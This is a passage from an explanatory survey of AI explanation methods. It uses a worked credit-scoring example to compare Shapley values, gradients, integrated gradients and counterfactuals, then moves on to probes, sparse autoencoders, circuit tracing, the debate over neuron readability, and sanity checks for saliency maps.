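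The applicant now has two different explanations for the same score of 80 from the same model. Each correctly answers a different question. The first divides up the 70-point difference between her score and that of someone with neither advantage. The second divides up the 50-point difference between her score and that of someone who already had a high income, and it credits debt with all 40 of the points that require both advantages. Unless an explanation states its baseline, she can't tell which comparison it makes.

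Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for the freedom to choose a baseline. A person refused a loan cannot change her age, so if the baseline has the same age, age receives no credit and the explanation includes only features she could change. They concede that choosing and interpreting a baseline is extra work, and that in some situations no baseline is compelling.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many implementations of gradient methods use an all-zero baseline by default. If the bank's model took income and debt in dollars, this baseline would represent somebody with no income and no debt, the worst possible value for income and the best for debt. In the example, this is the "low debt only" baseline, which gives income 60 points and debt none. A user who never looked at the setting could conclude that the model ignores debt.

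Averaging over many reference cases avoids relying on one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the model's average output a more intuitive starting point than an arbitrary single input. But an average is still a choice of comparison. In a linear model example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average height and weight receives zero attribution for both features when the baseline is the average person, however large the model's coefficients for those features are.

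### Correlated features

Averaging also raises the problem that features usually go together. Suppose that half the bank's applicants have both high income and low debt, and the other half have neither. The average score is 45, so the explanation has to divide 35 points. The user can fill in a missing feature in three ways:

- Draw it from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's other features. If income is known and debt is missing, half the draws have low debt and half have high, so the average score is 55. If only debt is known, it is 50. The Shapley values are 20 for income and 15 for debt. The literature usually calls this the interventional or marginal version.
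- Draw it only from people who share the known features. Everyone with high income also has low debt, so knowing either feature already raises the expected score to 80. The values are 17.5 each. This is the conditional version, the one Lundberg and Lee put in their definition of SHAP before simplifying it for computation.
- Follow a theory of cause and effect, an option that *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists. If high income causes people to pay off debts but low debt does not raise income, setting income to high brings low debt with it, while setting debt to low leaves income to chance. The values are 32.5 for income and 2.5 for debt.

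The first option uses the model's scores of 30 and 20 for applicants with exactly one advantage, and this population has no such people. The model never saw any in training, so those scores may be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids invented people but has a different defect. Compare the bank's model with a second one that reads only income and gives 80 for high and 10 for low:

| | Interventional (income, debt) | Conditional (income, debt) |
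|---|---|---|
| Model that reads both features | 20, 15 | 17.5, 17.5 |
| Model that reads income only | 35, 0 | 17.5, 17.5 |

Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models, because the models make the same prediction for every person who exists. These values give half the credit to a feature that the second model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such credit could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and although it used only three of its ten features, conditional values gave the other seven non-zero credit.

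Conditional Shapley values break down when data are sparse. If no other applicant has exactly the same income or debt, knowing either number identifies the applicant and fixes her score. Every feature then receives the same credit, whatever the model does. Treating nearly equal incomes as equal reduces the problem, but the user then has to decide how close they must be.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey describe one group, led by Dominik Janzing, that recommends the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Another group, led by Kjersti Aas, objects that in risk management the interventional version depends on how the model behaves at impossible inputs. The table supports the interventional version for determining whether the model uses a feature. The conditional version is right for measuring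 how much an observer learns about the score from knowing the applicant's debt, and for that purpose it is not a mistake to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a neural network, a program can compute how quickly the output changes as each input changes slightly, in a single backward pass through the network. This rate is the gradient, and a saliency map shows its size at every pixel:

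$$\phi_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If the credit formula also holds for values between 0 and 1, the gradient at the applicant's position is $20 + 40 = 60$ for income and $10 + 40 = 50$ for debt. These add up to 110, more than her score, because each includes the full 40 points for having both features. Gradients measure how the score responds to small changes in the inputs and are not meant to divide the score between the features.

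Gradients can also be zero for the features that matter most. Suppose the bank caps scores at 80, and another applicant has low debt and an income well above the low level ($x_1 = 1.5$). The formula gives 110, which the cap reduces to 80. A small change in either feature leaves the score at 80, so both gradients are zero, even though this person's income and debt are the reason for the high score. Neural networks often contain flat regions like this.

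Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients as a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The model's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the applicant's actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. For the original applicant and the baseline with neither advantage, income receives $\int_0^1 (20 + 40\alpha)\,d\alpha = 40$ and debt receives $\int_0^1 (10 + 40\alpha)\,d\alpha = 30$. For the applicant at the cap, income now receives about 43 and debt about 27, because the line from the baseline to her input passes through scores below the cap, where the gradients are not zero.

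The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. At each point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the gradient for that feature times the feature's total change. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the original applicant because the formula joins the four scores in a particularly simple way. If $40x_1x_2$ is replaced with $40x_1^2x_2$, the four scores stay the same. Shapley values use only those scores, so they are still 40 and 30. Integrated gradients change to about 47 and 23 because they depend on the model's behaviour at intermediate values. Sundararajan and Najmi describe Shapley values as averaging over routes along the edges of a cube, and integrated gradients as following its diagonal. With a black image as the baseline, the edges pass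 through images that mix black and original pixels, while the diagonal passes through dimmer versions of the whole picture. They consider the dimmer versions more realistic.

The method still needs a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for pictures. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so with that baseline a black pixel always receives an attribution of zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. Sarpong and Commey review alternatives, including a blurred copy of the picture and an average over training images, all of which have drawbacks. The user also has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives 20 to 300 as enough to come within 5 per cent.

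### Counterfactual explanations

A person who was refused a loan may care less about credit for the score than about how to get a better one. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, credit Sandra Wachter and colleagues with bringing counterfactual explanations to this field in 2017. Given an input $x$ and a desired output $\tilde y$, the method searches for the closest input $\tilde x$ that reaches it:

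$$\arg\min_{\tilde x}\, \max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(\tilde x) - \tilde y\big)^2 + d(x, \tilde x)$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and $d$ penalises distance from the original. The weight $\lambda$ balances them, and maximising over it forces the search to reach the target.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores 50, and it refuses an applicant with high income and high debt, who scores 30. Let $d$ be the sum of the changes in the two features. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the search moves debt a fifth of the way from high to low, which gives a score of 40, so the bank would still refuse the applicant. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the score reaches 49.9. As $\lambda$ grows, the change in debt approaches 40 per cent of the way from high to low, and the score approaches 50. Income does not change, because at this point changing debt raises the score more than an equal change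 in income would.

An attribution could have misled this applicant. Compared with the baseline of low income and high debt, her income gets 20 points and her debt gets none, because she and the baseline both have high debt. If she took the zero to mean that debt does not matter, she would overlook the easiest way to get the loan, which is to reduce her debt.

The answer depends on the distance function $d$, and measuring income and debt on different scales could make a pay rise the nearest change. The nearest change may also be impossible, such as becoming younger. State and colleagues describe later methods that restrict the search to changes a person can make, or return several different options. Their tool lets users add background knowledge as linear constraints and leave some features unspecified, so an applicant could ask which debts would be acceptable at her income. Even then, the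 method describes only what would change the current model's output, and the bank may replace that model before she has paid off the debt.

### What the user chooses without guidance

Zhong distinguishes "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" questions. Attributions are answers to versions of "why", and counterfactual explanations are answers to "how to". The table shows each method applied to the applicant who scores 80.

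| Method | Question it answers | Answer (income, debt) | What the user must set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best matches the scores of similar cases? | 52, 42 | Meaning of "off", width, length |
| Shapley, baseline "neither" | Why 80 and not 10? | 40, 30 | Baseline |
| Shapley, baseline "high income only" | Why 80 and not 30? | 0, 50 | Baseline |
| Gradient | How fast would the score move after a small change? | 60, 50 | Units of each feature |
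| Integrated gradients, baseline "neither" | How did the score build up as both features rose together? | 40, 30 | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that lowers the score to 50? | Income falls halfway to the low level | Target, distance, permitted changes |

The user also has to decide which output to explain. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that the most important feature, and even the sign of its contribution, can differ depending on whether the explanation is of a model's probability, its log-odds or the final decision. The choice of output also matters in the credit example. If the pass mark is 50, only an applicant with both advantages passes, so the two features share the credit for the decision equally. If it is 25, high income is enough and low debt is not, so income receives all the credit.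 The attributions for the score stay at 40 and 30 in both cases.

People often choose explanation methods for convenience. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Seventy-one per cent had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Fifty-three per cent cited ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 47 per cent cited popularity, and 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind the method. About a quarter complained of unclear parameter choices. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

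Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that studies should report alongside any attribution, because every method relies on assumptions. Reporting the baseline would let the credit applicant see what her application was compared with. The bank would still have to choose the baseline, however, and if it preferred to talk about debt, it could pick "high income only" and report that accurately. A later section covers experiments and theorems on whether such explanations are true of the model.

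### Use on language models

Each of these choices is harder for language models. The methods explain one number, but a language model writes text one fragment at a time, so the user first has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the whole answer. Deleting words from a prompt can leave ungrammatical text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. For integrated gradients on text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a baseline that replaces the list of numbers representing each word with zeros, which may not correspond to any word.

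The amount of computation per explanation varies enormously between methods. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients take 20 to 300 such pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took under three seconds for a collection of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. At one second per run, 5,000 runs of a language model would take 83 minutes, unless they ran in parallel. Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of components. A prompt divided into 20 paragraphs has 1,048,576 combinations, which would take twelve days at the same speed, and a prompt divided into 1,000 words has far too many to run. Users have to sample combinations or attribute the answer to whole sentences or paragraphs.

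The best shortcuts for computing Shapley values do not carry over to language models. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for decision trees. DeepSHAP approximates them for neural networks by passing contributions backwards from layer to layer. Sarpong and Commey note that it is exact only for simple architectures and is an empirical rule of thumb for more complex ones. Language models are among the complex ones because they rely on attention.

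Gradient methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can use them only on models whose developers publish the weights. For a commercial model available only through an interface, outsiders are limited to LIME, KernelSHAP and counterfactual search. These methods need many runs, and each run costs money.

Evidence about actual use on language models is indirect, because the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues and their count of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 both cover explanation projects of every kind. A language model sorted the papers by topic, and it agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a small sample of answers. Feature attribution and saliency maps made up 18 per cent of the papers, mechanistic interpretability 19 per cent, and explanations in terms of concepts, including sparse autoencoders, 31 per cent. Feature attribution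 was still the most common choice among the practitioners in 2026, but more of the research had moved to methods that examine a model's internal parts.

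## Approximating a whole model and examining its internal parts

An auditor who needs to explain a lender's opaque model as a whole, rather than a single decision, can fit a simpler model, called a global surrogate, that imitates the opaque one across all its inputs. She can also examine the opaque model's internal parts and try to work out what they do.

### Global surrogates

LIME fits a simple model near one input, and a global surrogate extends the idea to every input:

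1. Collect many inputs like those the model will meet in use. The correct answers are not needed.
2. Run the opaque model $f$ on each and record its output.
3. Train a readable model $g$, usually a shallow decision tree, to predict those outputs.
4. On inputs kept out of the training, measure how often the two agree.

For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer:

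$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built Trepan, an early program that approximated a neural network with a decision tree. It generated extra inputs and labelled them with the network, so it did not run short of examples as the tree branched.

High agreement does not show that two models work alike, as with the network that used height and its imitation that used shoe size. If every applicant has either both high income and low debt or neither, a tree that uses only income matches the bank's model perfectly, and so does one that uses only debt. An auditor who fitted the income tree would discover its error only when someone with high income and high debt applied, because the bank's model gives that person 30 and the tree predicts 80.

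The average agreement rate does not show where the mismatches fall. Suppose a tree matches 97 per cent of the model's decisions on 10,000 applicants. The other 300 could be borderline cases scattered across the population, or they could all be people from one small town whom the model refuses whatever their finances. The algorithm that grows a shallow tree chooses the questions that improve overall agreement most. A question about the town could add three percentage points at best, so the algorithm may choose a question about income instead. The auditor would then read a sensible tree that doesn't mention geography. Measuring agreement town by town would expose the problem, but she would have to suspect geography first. A deeper tree would agree more often, but it would be as hard to understand as the tree with 5,000 nodes described earlier.

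### Probes

Nothing in the surrogate procedure looks at the opaque model's own computation. Methods that do start from activations, the numbers that a network's individual units, or neurons, produce while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question. A linear probe computes

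$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler version, called "the dumbest possible technique". A researcher runs many texts about cats through a network with three neurons and averages each neuron's activations, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a direction. To score a new text for "cat", the researcher multiplies its activations by the list, neuron by neuron, and adds the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) would score about 0.67, and (0.1, 0.9, 0) would score 0.08.

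According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers found they could read syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a credit network might combine income and debt in one internal number and copy the applicant's age into another, which the next layer multiplies by zero. A probe would recover age perfectly, and an auditor might report age discrimination even though the network's decisions ignore age. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that probes find correlations without establishing causal use. To test whether the network uses the information,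 an auditor can erase it from the activations and see whether the output changes. In the credit network, setting the copy of age to zero would leave every score unchanged.

A probe may also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. A large enough classifier could learn to recognise cats from raw pixels, so its success on a layer's activations would reveal little about the layer. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random assignment of each word in the vocabulary to one of two groups. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence about the layer. Using only linear probes reduces the risk, but a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

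### Concept vectors and network dissection

Been Kim and colleagues at Google went a step beyond presence in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To ask whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, a user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The direction $v$ that points towards the striped side is the concept activation vector. The method then computes how fast the zebra output $h$ changes as the activations of a zebra photograph $x$ move in that direction:

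$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the concept scores 0.9. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with vectors made from random pictures and discard concepts whose scores are no different from those of the random vectors.

The result shows that a small change in this direction raises the zebra output, a sensitivity that a probe does not measure. Whether the direction represents "stripes" depends on the user's pictures. If most of them show striped shirts, $v$ may partly encode fabric. The user must also choose the concept beforehand, so they cannot use the method to discover that the classifier relies on something nobody proposed, such as dry grass.

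Network dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, begins with the neurons instead. They ran an image network on a large collection of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron they marked the region of each picture where it responded most strongly, $A$, and compared this with the region $C$ that people had outlined for a concept:

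$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

"Network Dissection" labelled a neuron a detector for the concept with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 300 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 300 out of 2,200, or 0.14. That is more than three times the threshold, yet 70 per cent of the neuron's region is not lamp. The label describes when the neuron tends to respond, and it can only be one of the concepts that people had outlined.

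A neuron that is easy to interpret is not necessarily important to the network. In 2018, DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image networks and measured the effect on performance. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), removing neurons that responded to a single recognisable class, such as cats, changed performance very little. A researcher who studied only the readable neurons would have missed much of what made the network work.

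### Superposition

Many neurons have no single obvious label. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from an earlier study of the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

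Part of the reason a neuron can respond to more than one concept is that a network can represent a concept as a pattern across several neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of activations. For example, a network could represent "cat" and "car" with one neuron each. It could also use the same two neurons for both concepts, setting both to 0.7 for a cat, and the first to 0.7 and the second to −0.7 for a car. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but no information is lost, and later layers can separate the concepts with simple arithmetic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* adds that the nonlinear functions in real networks somewhat favour using one neuron per concept, but do not eliminate mixed neurons.

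The leading explanation of why networks are hard to read is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) writes this as $M$ concepts in $D$ neurons, with $M \gg D$. It adds that the same layer can contain both readable and mixed neurons, perhaps because the network gives whole neurons to its most frequent or important concepts and packs the others together.

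An example with five concepts and two neurons shows how a network could benefit from representing more concepts than it has neurons, and how this can cause errors. Suppose the five concepts, A to E, correspond to directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only A is active, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1, the readings along its neighbours B and E are 0.31, and those along C and D are −0.81. If later layers ignore anything up to 0.31, they recover A correctly. Two neurons can therefore represent five concepts when only one is active at a time. But if A and C are active together, the reading along each falls to 0.19, and the reading along B rises to 0.62. The network would then detect B, which is absent, and miss A and C.

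Five of the ten possible pairs collide in this way. If each concept appears independently in one text out of 100, a collision happens about once in 2,000 texts, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of representing three extra concepts. If each appeared in half of all texts, errors would be frequent. Superposition should therefore suit rare concepts, and language has many of them.

If the hypothesis is right, the meaningful units inside a network are directions, which outnumber its neurons, so reading the network one neuron at a time is the wrong approach. In this literature, "feature" means such a direction rather than an input such as income.

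### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It has one hidden unit for each candidate feature, usually many more than the original layer has neurons, and its training objective allows only a few of them to be active at once. It encodes the activations $a$ as a long list $z$ and then rebuilds them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{e}}\,a + b_{\text{e}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{d}}\,z + b_{\text{d}}$$

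ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{d}}$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations from few features. Researchers do not specify the features in advance. They label them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is strongest, or have a language model do so.

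In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this to a single-layer language model. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements among them. Most of these could not be identified by looking at any single neuron. To check that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons, Anthropic had a person rate both without knowing which was which. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

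The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder underestimate activations. Suppose a feature's true activation is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. An estimate of 1 gives a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. An estimate of 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty. The reconstructed activation therefore differs from the original even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. Later designs reduce this bias, but Gao and colleagues still count reconstruction error among the basic limits of the method, because the features describe an approximation of the network.

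The penalty also merges features that occur together. Suppose the network represents a dog by adding two directions at right angles, one for "animal" and one for "dog", each at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training would favour the merged feature, and the autoencoder's "animal" feature would then be active for cats and horses but not for dogs. A person who labelled that feature from its strongest examples would probably call it "animal" and not notice the gap. Barez and colleagues list this effect, known as absorption, among the recognised failures, along with features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the same training starts from different random numbers.

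Some concepts may not be single directions. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects evidence that language models place the days of the week and the months on loops, and years of history on smooth curves. An autoencoder could split the loop of days into seven separate features that are each easy to label but no longer show that Sunday is next to Monday.

### Circuit tracing

To explain a model's output, researchers need to know which features caused which others, as well as which features the model has. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the connections between neurons contain understandable algorithms, called circuits. One circuit in an image network combined detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars.

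Anthropic's researchers combined the two ideas in March 2025. The method in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, runs in five steps:

1. Train a variant of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, that predicts what a layer will output from what goes into it. It therefore imitates the layer's calculation, where an ordinary autoencoder only rebuilds activations.
2. Swap the transcoders in for the original calculations on one prompt. Keep the attention weights, which determine how information moves between words, fixed at the values they had in the original model.
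3. Add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that the final output is the same.
4. Compute how much each active feature adds to each later one, and remove the weak links. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

For a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention distinguishes circuit tracing from probing. It showed that the model used the Texas features, whereas a probe could have shown only that "Texas" was present.

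The researchers acknowledged several limits. Without the corrections in step 3, the substitute picked the same next word as the original in only about half of cases, so it is a surrogate with modest agreement. A graph can show what the corrections affect but not what happens inside them. It also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another, because step 2 holds the attention weights fixed. In a companion study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were short, and Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits in one of them. Gao and colleagues find that even well-tested results of this kind are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

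### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the task required. As a result, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

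The finding does not mean that the features are wrong. An autoencoder may still help a researcher who does not know what to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of the thing to be detected. But the team tested both methods on the same task, and the probe, the simplest technique in the field, did better. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, cites a similar result, that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts inside language models and steering the models towards them. It also describes training the autoencoders as more art than science.

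Astral Codex Ten recounts how the mood changed as different teams mapped the same model and got different maps. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" also activated on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". OpenAI meanwhile began training networks with most connections absent from the start, an approach that a later section describes.

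In November 2026, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They considered it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing misses.

### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that neurons were poor units to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged part of that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and they built a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons. This avoids the autoencoders' reconstruction error because the neurons are part of the model itself.

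On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020) and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, including a well-known example from *Zoom In*. A neuron in Google's InceptionV1 image network responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* treated it as a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a 30 October revision in which he clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

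His explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each related to something it already detected. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would group unrelated things because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization groups things that are similar for the network's purposes. If Cammarata is right, neurons often seem polysemantic because researchers have failed to find the connection. He describes a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and some encoded web addresses, and writes that the addresses contained "pr" words when he decoded them.

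The essay's figures are easy to misread as a trend, because the earlier OpenAI project he led used a different test:

| Neurons examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 (2023) | A description written by GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activity, with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 (2026) | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, preliminary audit (2026) | One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

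The Qwen figure counts "poles", since a neuron in that model can be positive or negative and each side may have its own meaning. Another 7 per cent or so had two related functions, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. On thezvi's reading, the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the table's first and last rows. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent within GPT-2 XL compares results for the same model, but the definition of success still changed.

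Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and that the work does not significantly change the big picture. His objection is hard to dismiss, because a person who already knows what a neuron responds to can usually think of something that links the items. The link from "iy" to "Do it yourself" makes sense only to someone who has seen the whole chain, and nobody given the label alone would have predicted it. The V-shape account does better, since it covers pool tables and bullet trains and correctly predicts that round shapes suppress the neuron. Testing the 90 per cent figure would mean writing down each label first, then scoring how well it predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs,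 much as the 2023 project did. A companion paper with the technical details had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Nanda also objects that a complete picture of a neuron is hard to guarantee and that neurons act in combination. This would be a problem even if every label were right. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles are unexplained, between 65,000 and 131,000 remain, and an auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would have no reason to assume that it lies elsewhere. The neurons also form more than a trillion pairs. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron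 that researchers understand constrains what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. So far he has published labels for neurons, and the test of that expectation will be whether the labels let somebody predict what a large model does on new inputs.

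## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Nobody can compare an explanation directly with what an opaque model computes, because that computation is unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, train a model on a task whose rule they chose, delete the features the explanation ranks highest, or prove theorems about what a class of explanations can reveal.

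### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. A program that traces the edges in a photograph does not use the model, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this requirement.

In one test, they replaced a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. That network could only memorise, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two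 maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map that uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that gives crisper pictures by discarding negative values as it passes back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten zero.

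With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The old and new maps stayed similar if the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once if they counted the signs. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. For example, if four pixels have values 1, 0, 1 and 0 and a trained network has gradients of 2, 5, −1 and 3, the products are 2, 0, −1 and 0. If a random network has gradients of −1, 4, 3 and 2, the products are −1, 0, 3 and 0. A map that shows only size highlights the first and third pixels both times, because the other two are black. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that many methods produced sensible-looking maps for a network that could not classify anything.

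Researchers have since applied the same idea to methods that examine a network's internal parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised representations of words. It also cites a 2026 study in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on two measures, one for reading concepts from activations and one for changing the output by editing activations. A good score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that a trained sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, so they have a commercial interest in such failures. One of them, Julius Adebayo, was the first author of the 2018 tests.

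### Planting a known rule

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that scrambling a network's weights can leave a saliency map largely unchanged even when the method is not at fault. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset, show a handwritten digit and nothing else, so even an untrained network may respond to the digit. If the digit is the right thing to highlight in both the trained and the untrained network, we can't judge the method by the similarity of its maps.

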